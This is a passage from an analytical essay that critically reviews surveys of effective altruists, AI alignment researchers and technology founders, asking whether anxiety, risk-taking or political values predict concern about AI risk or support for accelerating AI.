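The results on empathy are compatible with the systemizing hypothesis. Effective altruists in the 2018 survey reported less concern for people in trouble than American undergraduates did, which Rethink Priorities attributed to the shortage of women in its sample. Law and colleagues, who used a more similar comparison group, found no significant difference in concern. However, their effective altruists were worse than the general population at identifying the emotion in written statements. Effective altruists somewhat resemble Baron-Cohen's systemizers, in that they appear to care about others as much as most people do, but read feelings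 less well and love abstract thought. But this resemblance rests on one task completed by about a hundred effective altruists.

On the maximising scales, effective altruists averaged 3.47 for the tendency to hold out for the best, such as the best phone or restaurant, against 3.52 in a sample of 335 American adults. According to Kara-Yakoubian, the pledgers were less inclined to maximise than other people. This result was less expected, because effective altruists want to do the most good they can. Someone's approach to charity may therefore be a poor guide to their temperament in daily life.

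### Does temperament go with concern about AI?

Effective altruists disagree about what to work on, so researchers can test whether traits predict a member's priorities. Rethink Priorities averaged each respondent's ratings of four longtermist causes, meaning those that affect humanity's long-run future: AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to human survival. It then subtracted the respondent's average rating for global poverty and mental health. A positive score meant the respondent favoured the longtermist causes.

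Personality predicted this score poorly. People who said they often tried to imagine how others felt gave somewhat lower priority to longtermist causes. This correlation was weak, but it survived controls for age and sex and a correction for the number of tests. Empathic concern and the habit of searching through every alternative were also weakly correlated with lower priority. None of the Big Five traits correlated with the score after controls, so there was no sign that more anxious members worried more about extinction.

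Range restriction might have hidden some links, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged. This is most likely for need for cognition, because so many respondents scored near the maximum. Suppose the standard deviation of scores is a third larger in the general public than among effective altruists. By the formula for range restriction, a correlation of 0.3 in the public would shrink to 0.23 inside the movement, which would still be easy to detect in a sample of 1,500. A correlation of 0.1 would shrink to less than 0.08 and might not remain significant after the correction.

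That explanation works less well for the missing link with neuroticism, because scores had a standard deviation of 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the sample contained plenty of both anxious and calm people. The crude scale would have weakened any correlation, but not enough to hide a sizeable one. If half the variation in the scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.2 would still appear as 0.14. The data are therefore evidence against a moderate link between anxiety and concern about extinction among effective altruists, though a slight one remains possible.

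Rethink Priorities calculated the score by subtraction, which could also hide a link between anxiety and concern about AI. If anxious members cared more about AI but also more about mental health, the two would cancel out. The score also combines AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it measures what people want to prioritise, which may differ from how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Even the link with perspective taking could result from who joins effective altruism. If some people join out of sympathy for the poor and others because of abstract arguments about the future, the less sympathetic members will mostly be those who joined for the arguments, whether or not sympathy and longtermist priorities are linked in the general public.

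### Ten significant results out of fifty-five

Before Rethink Priorities published its analysis, a student learning data science had studied the same question using the 2018 data and found a more striking result. The student took nearly 1,200 respondents and, for each of 11 causes, compared the Big Five scores of people who called it the top priority with those of people who thought it should receive no resources. With five traits, this took 55 t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would normally produce. Ten of the differences were significant at the 5% level.

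If personality had nothing to do with priorities, about 5% of the 55 tests, or 2.75, would still come out significant. Ten did, and the student concluded that most of them were probably real. A reader calculated a 0.04% chance of getting ten or more by luck, which is right if the tests are independent. These tests weren't independent because the same people appeared in many of the comparisons, so one unusual group of respondents could have produced several significant results. Six of the nine results the student described involved two causes, mental health and improving rationality.

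Even if ten significant results are too many to be due to chance, nobody can tell which of them are real. The smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real one) was 0.009, for the finding that people who favoured work on climate change were more conscientious. The simplest correction for 55 tests divides 5% by 55, which gives a threshold of about 0.0009, and none of the ten results meets it. Another reader recommended the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a gentler correction that limits the share of false alarms among the findings, but none of the ten passes that either.

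Comparing extreme groups made the results even less reliable. Few respondents thought that any given cause deserved nothing, and the comparison left out everyone in between. It also makes weak relationships look strong. If a trait correlates at 0.1 with enthusiasm for a cause, it accounts for only 1% of the variation in enthusiasm, yet the top and bottom tenths in enthusiasm will differ on the trait by a *d* of about 0.35. That is almost as much as young male effective altruists differed from the norm in neuroticism. When Rethink Priorities' own analyst used the whole range of answers, he mostly found no relationship between personality and cause.

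The student also did not control for sex. Women in the survey supported work on climate change much more than men did, and women tend to score higher on conscientiousness. These differences alone would make supporters of climate work look more conscientious, even if conscientiousness were unrelated to support among men and among women.

The post included the student's predictions, written before the analysis, that openness would go with support for AI safety, conscientiousness with support for animal welfare, and low emotional stability with support for mental health. All three predictions failed. Supporters and opponents of mental health work differed less on emotional stability than on any other trait, which makes it a little less likely that mental health ratings hid a link between anxiety and AI in Rethink Priorities' score. The student later described the project as mostly for fun, and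 none of the nine results in the post concerned AI safety.

### Students who had not joined

Everyone in the 2018 survey already had some connection with effective altruism. A few years later, Caviola, Morrissey and Lewis surveyed New York University students to see who might be drawn to it, and analysed the answers of 938. Only 7.4% could explain what effective altruism was. After reading a one-page introduction, a quarter of the students agreed fairly strongly with the ideas.

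The students also completed two scales that Caviola had developed with colleagues. Expansive altruism is the willingness to spend time or money on helping others, including distant strangers. Effectiveness-focus is the willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even when this means turning someone away. Both went with agreement:

| Correlation with | Effectiveness-focus | Expansive altruism |
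|---|---|---|
| Agreement with effective altruism | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Interest in learning more about it | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Agreement with the case for reducing existential risk | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The correlations are moderate, and the movement's influence can't explain most of them because so few students knew of it. The correlations show that people who have never met an effective altruist already differ in how much the ideas appeal to them.

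But the scales measure moral outlook more than temperament. One item on the effectiveness-focus scale states that the most important consideration is doing the most good with the available resources, which is close to a definition of effective altruism. When the researchers built the scales, they also dropped items that did not predict interest in the movement, and a critic objected that this exaggerates how well the scales predict that interest. The survey did not include the Big Five, so it cannot show whether anxious or calm students were more receptive.

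Agreement also rarely led to joining. About 63% of the students could imagine giving a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 27% said they wanted a newsletter. But when the researchers offered a link at the end, 2.3% clicked it, and at most two students signed up. The survey can show who would like effective altruism on a first reading, but the few who go on to join may differ from other sympathisers in ways nobody measured.

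The table is also relevant to the weak link between perspective taking and priorities within the movement. Among effective altruists, the people who most readily imagined others' feelings gave the long-term future slightly less priority. Among students, the more altruistic were more receptive to the case for preventing extinction. The two surveys asked different questions, and one item on the altruism scale concerns people thousands of years from now, which probably strengthens the correlation among students. Still, such a reversal would be expected if some people join the movement out of sympathy and others because of abstract arguments.

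The students who agreed also did not look much like the movement. Agreement was unrelated to sex, and students of science and technology were no more likely to agree than others, though they were more likely to have heard of effective altruism. Some of the movement's technical bias may therefore come from where people learn about it. Its shortage of women may come partly from departures. A reader of *EA Survey 2018 Series* pointed to attendance records from London in which men and women first came in equal numbers but women were less likely to return. In an earlier survey of American adults, however, 73% of the 75 people who scored high on both scales were men, although men made up only 54% of the sample.

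The students' views of AI fit the self-selection explanation least well. They read an argument that AI safety was one of the most important problems to work on, because some experts considered uncontrolled AI the biggest threat of human extinction and believed it could happen this century. On average, they rated the argument's plausibility 3.9 out of 7, just below the midpoint. Students who agreed with effective altruism found it only slightly more plausible, with a correlation of 0.15. Religious students also found it more plausible, with the same correlation, while students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, found it less plausible, with a correlation of −0.13.

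About 80% of effective altruists in 2018 were atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious, and the New York students who knew of the movement tended to have higher SAT scores. So effective altruism seems to recruit heavily among people who are, if anything, slower than average to accept a brief case for the danger of AI. Caviola, Morrissey and Lewis suggested that high scorers may be more critical of radical claims made with little supporting information. If so, members who now accept the danger were probably persuaded by something longer than a paragraph, which they may have read before or after joining.

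## The 2024 survey of alignment researchers and the anxiety hypothesis

The idea that anxious people become safety advocates had little support until 2024, when a survey of alignment researchers seemed to confirm it. AE Studio, a for-profit company that does its own alignment research, posted the questionnaire on LessWrong early that year, and about 125 people responded. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported that respondents scored above the general population on neuroticism. The LessWrong test of 2012 and the EA Survey of 2018 had both suggested the opposite.

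AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause other than technical alignment. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers both groups. They answered the same psychological scales, so people who work on AI can be compared with people who share much of their outlook but work on something else.

AE Studio openly favours what it calls neglected approaches, lines of alignment research that few others pursue. Most respondents doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment, and the company took this as a reason to fund such approaches. It also suggested that researchers' caution might keep them from bold work. The company's preference for neglected approaches is unlikely to have affected anyone's personality score, but it may have affected what the company concluded from the scores.

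### Who answered

AE Studio promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each respondent who currently had grant funding. It donated $3,720, which corresponds to 93 people, or about three quarters of the sample. Most respondents were under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

Readers disagreed about whether these people represented the field. One LessWrong user had started the questionnaire and given up because it was long and asked things he didn't care to answer. He expected busy, established researchers to do the same, which would leave a more junior group, and he suspected that many of the "organisation leaders" ran small or informal projects. AE Studio replied that respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and some twenty other places, that about 80% had funding, and that about 75%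 had done this work for more than a year. It added that $40 for 15 minutes came to $160 an hour. (A respondent who commented on AE Studio's *survey for alignment researchers*, the post that invited people to take part, had needed 30 minutes, which halves the rate.)

The list of employers is weak evidence, since one respondent was enough to put an employer on it. The figures on funding and experience are better evidence, and suggest that most respondents were alignment researchers. But the critic was probably right about the leaders. Of the respondents, 22 (about 18%) said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, which would be a strangely high proportion in a field where most people worked for large employers.

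Another respondent had heard of the survey in a chat channel of AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field that was short of money at the time. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations, although only seven respondents said they were involved with it. This respondent found in the published results that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. The two groups' personality answers hardly seemed to differ. If that quick check is right, a sample with too many junior people would misrepresent the field's opinions more than its personality.

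### Higher than Brazilians

Alignment researchers scored significantly above the comparison group on four of the Big Five traits. The gap was largest for neuroticism, followed by openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Berg and colleagues suggested that heightened sensitivity to negative emotion and an aversion to risk may be part of what draws people to AI safety.

This explanation holds only if the anxiety came before the work. The survey included both newcomers and veterans, so comparing their anxiety scores would provide a rough check. If the work makes people anxious, the veterans should score higher, unless the most anxious have already left.

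The word "significantly" also indicates little about the size of the gap. With 125 people in one group and several thousand in the other, any *d* above about 0.18 is statistically significant at the usual threshold. A gap that small would put the average alignment researcher at only the 57th percentile of the comparison group. Berg and colleagues described researchers as "moderately neurotic".

Rethink Priorities raised a more basic problem when it published its analysis of the 2018 EA Survey, partly in response to AE Studio. AE Studio's "general population" appeared to consist only of people from Brazil. Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions*, had given a Portuguese translation of the Big Five Inventory to 3,565 Brazilian adults, 44% of them from a single state. They recruited participants through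 social networks and emails to universities between September and November 2020. Between 72% and 78% of the participants were women (the paper's count and its percentage disagree).

Some of these features should have made the comparison group more anxious, which would have hidden a gap instead of creating one. If women score 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism, a group that is three quarters women should average about 0.26 standard deviations above a group that is one tenth women. The Brazilians also answered in the first year of a pandemic. Yet they averaged 2.0 out of 5 on the 20-question version of the inventory and 2.4 on the 10-question version. Either they were unusually calm or their scores mean something different from those of English-speaking researchers.

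The scoring may be at fault. Participants rated each statement from 1 to 5, so nobody's average should fall below 1, but the table of norms begins at 0. The table also contains at least one error, a score of 7.75 on a scale that ends at 5. AE Studio noted that it had "zero-indexed" the trait scores, meaning it made them start at 0. This may have put the two sets of scores on the same scale or left them a point apart. A one-point error would shift the neuroticism gap substantially, by a *d* of 0.7 or 0.8.

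The other traits also suggest that the comparison scores were too low. Brazilians who scored higher on neuroticism tended to score slightly lower on openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, so an unusually anxious group would normally be a little below average on those three traits. AE Studio's alignment researchers were above average on all three, and its effective altruists outscored the Brazilians on all five traits. The extraversion result is especially hard to believe. The typical LessWrong reader in 2012 was at about the 22nd percentile for extraversion, and effective altruists in 2018 averaged 3.74 out of 7, just below the midpoint.

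One reader who was surprised by the extraversion score said that the alignment researchers they had met socialised far more than most people, for example at conferences and in research groups. The reader, a self-described strong introvert, added that they probably could not have worked in AI safety without actively socialising and often approaching people. If others had the same experience, the field may select for sociability even though the websites around it do not. But the simpler explanation is that AE Studio compared its respondents with the wrong people.

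### Alignment researchers against effective altruists

Comparing AE Studio's two groups with each other avoids the Brazilian sample. If anxiety draws people to AI safety in particular, alignment researchers should be more neurotic than effective altruists who work on malaria or farm animals. AE Studio reported no such difference. It found that the effective altruists were more conscientious and agreeable, and its test statistics imply a *d* of about 0.3 for each trait.

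With groups of this size, a difference in neuroticism of *d* = 0.2 could easily go undetected. The alignment sample also had more men, which would lower its average neuroticism by a *d* of roughly 0.1, and more people in their twenties, which would raise it. The comparison therefore can't rule out a slight link between anxiety and work on AI, but it makes a large one unlikely.

It can't rule out that anxious people are drawn to both groups. For that, the relevant evidence is the 2018 survey, which reached the opposite conclusion about effective altruists:

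| | 2018 EA Survey | AE Studio's survey of effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | About 1,500 | About 250 |
| Who qualified | Anyone who identified as an effective altruist | People active for more than five hours a week outside technical alignment |
| Questionnaire | Ten Item Personality Inventory | Short form of the Big Five Inventory |
| Comparison group | Volunteers in an online study of musical taste, matched by age and sex | Brazilian volunteers, unmatched |
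| Neuroticism | Men scored lower | The group scored higher |

Berg suggested that the surveys might conflict because the movement had begun to attract a different kind of person in the six years between them. David Moss of Rethink Priorities thought this unlikely, since the movement's balance of ages and sexes had barely changed. Differences in commitment don't explain the conflict either, since the most active volunteers in the 2018 survey were, if anything, slightly calmer than the rest.

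The choice of questions clearly affected the scores for agreeableness. The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey seemed much more agreeable than those surveyed in 2018, and Berg pointed out that his questionnaire had no item like "critical, quarrelsome", which counted against agreeableness in the earlier survey. Many effective altruists had described themselves in that survey as both sympathetic and quarrelsome. Berg wondered whether they had taken "critical" to mean open-minded, but Moss found that answers to that item had almost exactly zero correlation with answers to the items on openness, so Berg's guess was probably wrong.

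Nobody found an equally clear cause for the gap in neuroticism. The comparison groups probably explain much of it, but not all, because Rethink Priorities also compared the two samples of effective altruists directly and still found lower neuroticism in its own. That comparison depends on converting a seven-point scale with two questions per trait into another format, which could introduce error.

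The 2018 result for effective altruists is more credible because that study included six times as many people and compared them with others of the same age and sex. This also weakens the finding about alignment researchers. AE Studio compared them with the same Brazilian sample against which effective altruists had looked anxious, and it found no difference in neuroticism between alignment researchers and effective altruists. If effective altruists are about average or a little calmer, alignment researchers probably are too. A fair test would compare the researchers with programmers or academics of the same age and sex from the same countries.

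### Caution, patience and optimism

Anxiety is only one reason someone might dwell on danger, and AE Studio also measured willingness to take risks. On the General Risk Propensity Scale, which runs from 1 to 5, fewer than 15% of alignment researchers scored 4 or more. Berg and colleagues concluded that they "aren't huge risk-takers".

This finding is weaker than it sounds. Scores followed roughly a bell curve that leaned slightly towards caution. In a group centred on the midpoint of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% would score 4 or more, so a figure just under 15% is unremarkable. AE Studio compared the researchers only with the effective altruists it surveyed, who gave similar answers, and not with the public. The result suggests that the field contains few thrill-seekers, but it doesn't show that timid people are more likely to join.

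The researchers were also patient. AE Studio used questions from the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which offers people a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Psychologists summarise the answers with a number *k*, using the formula

present value = delayed amount / (1 + *k* × delay in days).

$100 in 100 days is worth $50 today to someone with a *k* of 0.01, and about $91 to someone with a *k* of 0.001. More than 70% of alignment researchers had extremely low values of *k*, as did most effective altruists. AE Studio thought this was consistent with caring about the long-term future.

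It may also fit people who don't need the money this month. Someone with savings has little reason to give up $30 to be paid sooner, whatever they think about future generations. AE Studio reported only one link between patience and opinion, and it was small. Less patient researchers were keener on theoretical alignment work, with a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for under 4% of the variation. AE Studio tested many such links, and this one had a p-value of 0.03, so it may be due to chance.

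The leaders of alignment organisations stood out for their optimism, which fits the anxiety hypothesis badly. Many were extremely optimistic on a scale about life in general, with items such as having a "glass-half-full" mentality. Berg and colleagues thought this optimism was part of what motivates good leaders. The group included only about 22 people, and if the critic was right, some of them ran very small projects. But starting any organisation probably takes optimism, so a field whose members are worried about AI could still be led by people who expect things to turn out well.

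Researchers in general were also less gloomy than they thought their colleagues were. The survey asked for their own views and their guesses about the community's views. They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before artificial general intelligence arrived than they expected others to be. Most did not expect such AI within five years, but they believed that the community did. If newcomers choose the field partly for its reputation for alarm, they may find calmer colleagues than they expected, and they may also exaggerate their own alarm to fit in.

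### Politics and the value of liberty

About 55% of alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, and four called themselves conservative. Among the effective altruists, about 80% were progressive and two people were conservative. The near absence of conservatives matches the LessWrong censuses and sets both groups apart from the general public much more than any personality difference AE Studio found. Both groups could have few conservatives without any selection by views on AI, since they recruit heavily from young graduates and from websites with few conservative readers.

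The survey also included a questionnaire on moral values, which AE Studio scored on three scales. Traditionalism covers respect for authority and social norms, compassion covers care for the vulnerable, and liberty covers individual freedom, the right to personal wealth and resistance to government control. Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Their liberty scores were spread around the middle, with alignment researchers leaning slightly towards liberty and effective altruists slightly away from it.

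Berg and colleagues then tested whether traits and values could predict a researcher's opinions about alignment. They used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and combines their predictions. Each tree predicts a respondent's opinion through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether their liberty score is above 3.5. The trees differ because each one uses a random selection of people and traits. The team also gave more weight to people with uncommon opinions, so that the program could not do well by always predicting the most common one.

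The forest predicted positions on various questions significantly better than chance. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of support for "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Researchers' self-control was the most useful predictor of how promising they found attempts to control AI systems, a result AE Studio called intriguing.

AE Studio showed the accuracy for each question in a chart and gave no figures in its text. In a sample this small, accuracy can be "significantly above chance" and still be low. If a question has two equally common answers, guessing would classify about 62 of 125 people correctly, and the forest would need to classify only 74 correctly, or 59%, for the difference to be significant. A single trait that correlates at 0.3 with the opinion would predict it about as well.

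Above-chance prediction does show that people within the field who differ in traits and values also tend to differ in their opinions, provided that the team tested the random forest on respondents it had not used to build it. A random forest can fit the data it was built on almost perfectly. The ranking of predictors is less reliable. With only 125 people, replacing a few respondents could change which trait ranks first, and when two traits overlap, the forest may attribute their shared predictive power to either one. The ranking also doesn't show whether a link is positive or negative. AE Studio presumably assumed that researchers who value liberty are less keen on a pause, which is plausible but needs a separate check.

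Even if the link with liberty is solid, it has little to do with temperament. The liberty scale measures how people feel about government control, and a pause would probably require a government to control what companies build. The link may simply reflect that people who dislike government restrictions also oppose a pause. Supporting a pause is also different from believing AI is dangerous, so a researcher who distrusts the state could be as worried about AI as other researchers but closer to the accelerationists on policy.

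The forest model also can't show who joins the field, because everyone in the sample already belonged to it. It could help test one part of the anxiety hypothesis, the claim that more neurotic researchers are more worried about AI. If anxiety were a major source of that worry, neuroticism should be a good predictor of support for a pause. It was not the top predictor, though it may have been the second, and range restriction may have weakened it. AE Studio called the project exploratory and asked others to replicate it. The code and anonymised answers are public in its *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can look up the correlation between neuroticism and support for a pause, or replace the Brazilian norms with better ones.

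## Surveys of technology founders: risk-taking and views on regulation

The surveys described so far covered people in or near the safety camp. Technology founders are among the most visible accelerationists, so they provide the closest large samples for testing the guess that risk-takers become accelerationists. Researchers have measured founders' appetite for risk, inferred their personalities from their tweets and asked what they want from government. They did not report whether founders expect AI to cause a catastrophe, so the results are only indirect evidence about accelerationists.

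### Founders and employees in the same building

*Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members* (Kerr, Kerr and Dalton, 2019) surveyed the tenants of CIC, a company that rents offices to start-ups, investors and branches of large firms. In 2017 CIC sent the questionnaire to 5,645 people in the Boston area and St. Louis. About a quarter responded, and the researchers analysed 999 responses, including those of roughly 185 founders. The others were leaders who had not founded their company, employees who had filed a patent, and ordinary employees, who made up more than half the sample. This is a better comparison group than most, since everyone worked in the same few buildings. The researchers also controlled for factors including age, sex, education and industry experience.

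Respondents rated how much they enjoyed taking risks in general, and financial risks in particular, on ten-point scales. As a reward for finishing the survey, they chose between a $5 gift card and an entry in a lottery for a $2,000 gift card. The lottery entry was worth $2 on average, which implies about a one in a thousand chance of winning.

Depending on the measure, founders' tolerance of risk was 22% to 41% higher than that of ordinary employees. It was 13% to 24% higher for leaders who were not founders and 5% to 16% higher for employees with patents. These percentages are relative differences, not values of Cohen's *d*, and the groups could still overlap a lot. For example, if 55% of ordinary employees chose the lottery, 67% to 78% of founders would have chosen it, so most people in both groups would have made the same choice.

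The lottery is an odd test of boldness, because its average payoff was lower than the $5 people could take instead. Even among people who rated their general enjoyment of risk at 7 or lower, 59% chose the lottery. With so little at stake, the choice may reflect a taste for long shots or indifference to $5 more than a willingness to lose something important. The lottery does have the advantage of recording what people did. Founders' lead over other leaders was weakest on the lottery, and Kerr and colleagues thought founders might have exaggerated their boldness on the rating scales because people expect founders to be bold.

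A single survey can't show whether risk-takers start companies or whether starting a company makes people more comfortable with risk. Still, according to the World Economic Forum (2019), researchers have consistently found that people who choose a new venture over a salary are more tolerant of risk, but have not agreed on a typical entrepreneurial personality.

Founders' Big Five scores were similar to those of ordinary employees, except that founders tended to be more open and more neurotic. Their higher neuroticism counts against a simple division of the AI debate into worriers and founders. Founders stood out more for their belief in their own abilities, their need for achievement, their innovativeness and their sense of control over their lives. The survey on pessimism aversion linked this sense of control with favourable attitudes to AI, so founders could be unusually keen on AI for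 reasons unrelated to their appetite for risk.

Leaders' traits were also poor predictors of their employees' traits. Personality depended more on a person's role than on their company. At least for firms as small as most of these, that doesn't fit Schneider's idea that people in an organisation come to resemble each other. So even if accelerationist founders are risk-takers, their employees may not be.

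### Personality from tweets

McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, studied many more founders by using tweets instead of a questionnaire. They identified 32,732 founders who were listed in Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, and active on Twitter. They ran each founder's tweets through Watson Personality Insights, a commercial IBM service.

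To build the service, IBM asked a group of Twitter users to complete a personality questionnaire and collected their tweets. One program represented each word as a list of numbers, giving similar lists to words that tend to appear together. Another program learned which lists went with which questionnaire scores. The service could then estimate from a stranger's tweets how that person would have answered the questionnaire. *25 Tweets to Know You* (2017) describes a similar method designed for small amounts of text. McCarthy's team accepted founders with little more than 150 words of tweets.

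The team trained a classifier to distinguish 4,400 founders, whose companies had each raised more than $100,000, from 6,685 employees. Using only the inferred traits, it correctly identified 77% of the founders and 88% of the employees, an average of 82.5%. The biggest difference was in adventurousness, a component of openness that covers a liking for variety and for starting new things. Founders also appeared less modest and more active.

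The choice of employees made the task easier, because they came from 112 occupations in which almost nobody is a founder, such as cashier, zoologist and detective. It is probably much easier to tell a founder from a detective than from a programmer in the same workplace, which is closer to the comparison Kerr's team made.

The inferred scores also match people's own answers only loosely. *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2019) cites IBM's own figure for the average correlation between the two, 0.33, which corresponds to 11% of the variation. That was typical of such methods. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reviewed 220 papers and put the credible upper limit between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait. By comparison, two different Big Five questionnaires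 usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9. Early large language models did no better than IBM's service. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged a correlation of 0.29 from Facebook posts.

Averaging over thousands of people would remove most of the random error here, but not systematic error. Founders tweet about launches, investors and new products far more than cashiers do. If the service counts such words as signs of adventurousness, founders will seem adventurous whatever their temperament.

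A rough calculation suggests that much of the classifier's success probably came from how people in different jobs write. A classifier can sort two groups of equal size with 82.5% accuracy only if they differ by about 1.9 standard deviations on its combined score. If the inferred traits correlate at 0.33 with the real ones, and founders write differently only because of their personalities, then the two groups' real personalities would have to differ by almost six standard deviations on the same combination of traits. For comparison, *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* gives 0.2 to 0.5 as the typical size of links between broad personality traits and entrepreneurial outcomes.

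Hickman's team tested the service on speech. They asked 180 people to record short videos about something personal and gave the service the transcripts. The inferred scores for extraversion and conscientiousness had almost no correlation with people's ratings of themselves. For neuroticism the correlation was −0.20 with people's own ratings and −0.41 with observers' ratings, so people the service scored as more anxious tended to be rated as calmer. IBM had designed the service for tweets, and it presumably works better on them. But founders use Twitter partly to promote their companies, so their tweets may differ from those IBM used to build it. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledged that people present themselves selectively online and that a business failure can change the tone of a founder's posts.

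### Founders who lasted

Survivorship bias would remain a problem even if personality scores were perfect. Researchers mostly find founders whose companies still exist, and the traits that help a company last may differ from those that lead someone to start one. Kerr's sample included only founders who were still paying rent. McCarthy's team compared employees only with founders who had raised money, and warned that failed companies may delete their Crunchbase profiles.

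Suppose that 30% of employees and 30% of people who start companies are bold, so boldness has no effect on who becomes a founder. If half of the bold founders but only a quarter of the cautious ones are still in business after five years, 46% of the remaining founders will be bold. A researcher who compared them with employees might wrongly conclude that bold people are more likely to start companies. If bold founders failed more often instead, a survey of the survivors would make founders look more cautious than the full group that started companies.

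In a review of research since 2000, Kerr, Kerr and Xu separated studies of who becomes a founder from studies of how well founders do and who gives up. Kerr's CIC survey contains some hints about these later stages. People who had founded at least two companies reported more tolerance of risk than first-time founders, as did leaders whose companies had raised more than $250,000. Perhaps risk-takers keep going longer and raise more money, or perhaps surviving one risky venture makes the next less frightening.

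*Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* reports very large differences between successful founders and two other groups, aspiring entrepreneurs and corporate managers. The differences ranged from a *d* of 0.83 to 1.77 on characteristics drawn from founders' stories and interviews with experts. Wanting to be a founder can't explain the gap between successful founders and aspiring entrepreneurs, since both groups want that. The characteristics may have helped the founders succeed, but people whose companies have done well also have good reason to describe themselves as the sort of person who succeeds.

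The founders who speak for accelerationism have also been selected for success, because someone who lost everything on a start-up rarely gets an audience for a manifesto. A founder whose gamble succeeded may conclude that bold bets usually succeed. In that case, some of the accelerationists' optimism would come from good luck, and people with the same temperament but worse luck might not share it.

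### Higher taxes and fewer rules

Accelerationists want few restrictions on AI, and someone could hold that position because they dislike regulation, without being unusually willing to take risks. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, examined whether technology entrepreneurs dislike regulation. In February 2017 they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed on Crunchbase and received 691 responses. They kept the roughly 600 from American citizens or residents. Most of these respondents were millionaires, and the typical respondent's company had raised well over $1 million. They also put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

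One question asked whether the government should tightly regulate business and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes:

| | Regulate and tax | Tax only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 18% | 60% | 3% | 19% |
| Democratic donors | 63% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
| Republican donors | 3% | 21% | 2% | 75% |
| Democrats in the public | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% |
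| Republicans in the public | 29% | 35% | 9% | 27% |
| Millionaires in the public | 32% | 30% | 9% | 29% |

The entrepreneurs were the only group in which a majority wanted taxes on the wealthy but not tight regulation. Three quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 82% favoured universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% also thought it was too difficult to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Fewer than a quarter wanted a libertarian society in which government provides only defence and police, a smaller share than among ordinary Democrats.

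People who run technology companies have an interest in avoiding regulation. To see whether this explained their views, Broockman and colleagues asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% thought Uber's increases were fair and 96% thought the florists' were. Most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists' increases were unfair. Technology entrepreneurs don't gain from higher flower prices, so their answers probably reflect a general view of markets.

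Their opposition to regulation had limits, however. The researchers asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in six industries, and scored the answers from 0 for an increase to 1 for a decrease. For drones, self-driving cars and internet data, the published figures imply an average of about 0.35 among the entrepreneurs. If "stay the same" counted as 0.5, the average entrepreneur leaned towards somewhat more regulation of these technologies, though less than Democrats did. Someone who wants fewer rules for business in general may still want more for a particular product. Answers about self-driving cars in 2017 are a poor guide to what founders now want for AI, and several leading technology figures have since backed Donald Trump.

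### Students before the money and the career

The entrepreneurs' views could have come from their wealth or their years of running a company. In March 2018, Broockman's team therefore surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, the American university whose graduates start the most technology companies. They compared computer science students, many of whom would enter the industry, with biology students.

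Among the computer science students, 57% wanted to tax the wealthy without tightly regulating business, almost the same share as among the entrepreneurs. Only 39% of the biology students did, close to the figure for ordinary Democrats. The computer scientists also agreed with the entrepreneurs about Uber and the florists, while the biologists did not. Most of these students had presumably not made money from technology, managed anyone or survived a start-up, so the comparison avoids survivorship bias and the effects of getting rich or managing people.

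The student survey is some of the best evidence that people with a certain worldview choose technology before the industry can change them. It is still weaker than the study of German men and the army, because the students had already chosen their subject when they answered. Computer science students might have picked up a liking for markets from classmates or recruiters. They might also have been thinking of their future interests, although that would not explain why so many wanted to tax the rich, a group some of them could expect to join. Computer science also attracts more men than biology does, and the raw percentages are not adjusted for this. The researchers added the student survey after reviewers commented on their paper, so they did not preregister predictions for it as they had for the main surveys.

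The students' views on unions suggest that some of the entrepreneurs' opinions formed later. The computer science students resembled other Democrats, whereas three quarters of the entrepreneurs wanted unions to have less power, perhaps because people change their minds once they have employees. But the two groups also differ in age, and most computer science students never start a company, so the few who do may have been hostile to unions all along. Still, most likely a general fondness for markets comes first, and running a business adds more specific opinions.

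If the same is true of accelerationists, many of them may have distrusted regulators before they had any opinion about AI. Similarly, alignment researchers' views on a pause seemed to depend partly on how much they valued liberty.

### Private bets and shared dangers

Kerr's team measured founders' attitudes toward risks to themselves, mostly financial ones. A founder who bets her savings on a company chooses that risk and can usually recover if she loses. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would also kill people who had never agreed to the risk, and nobody would get a chance to try again.

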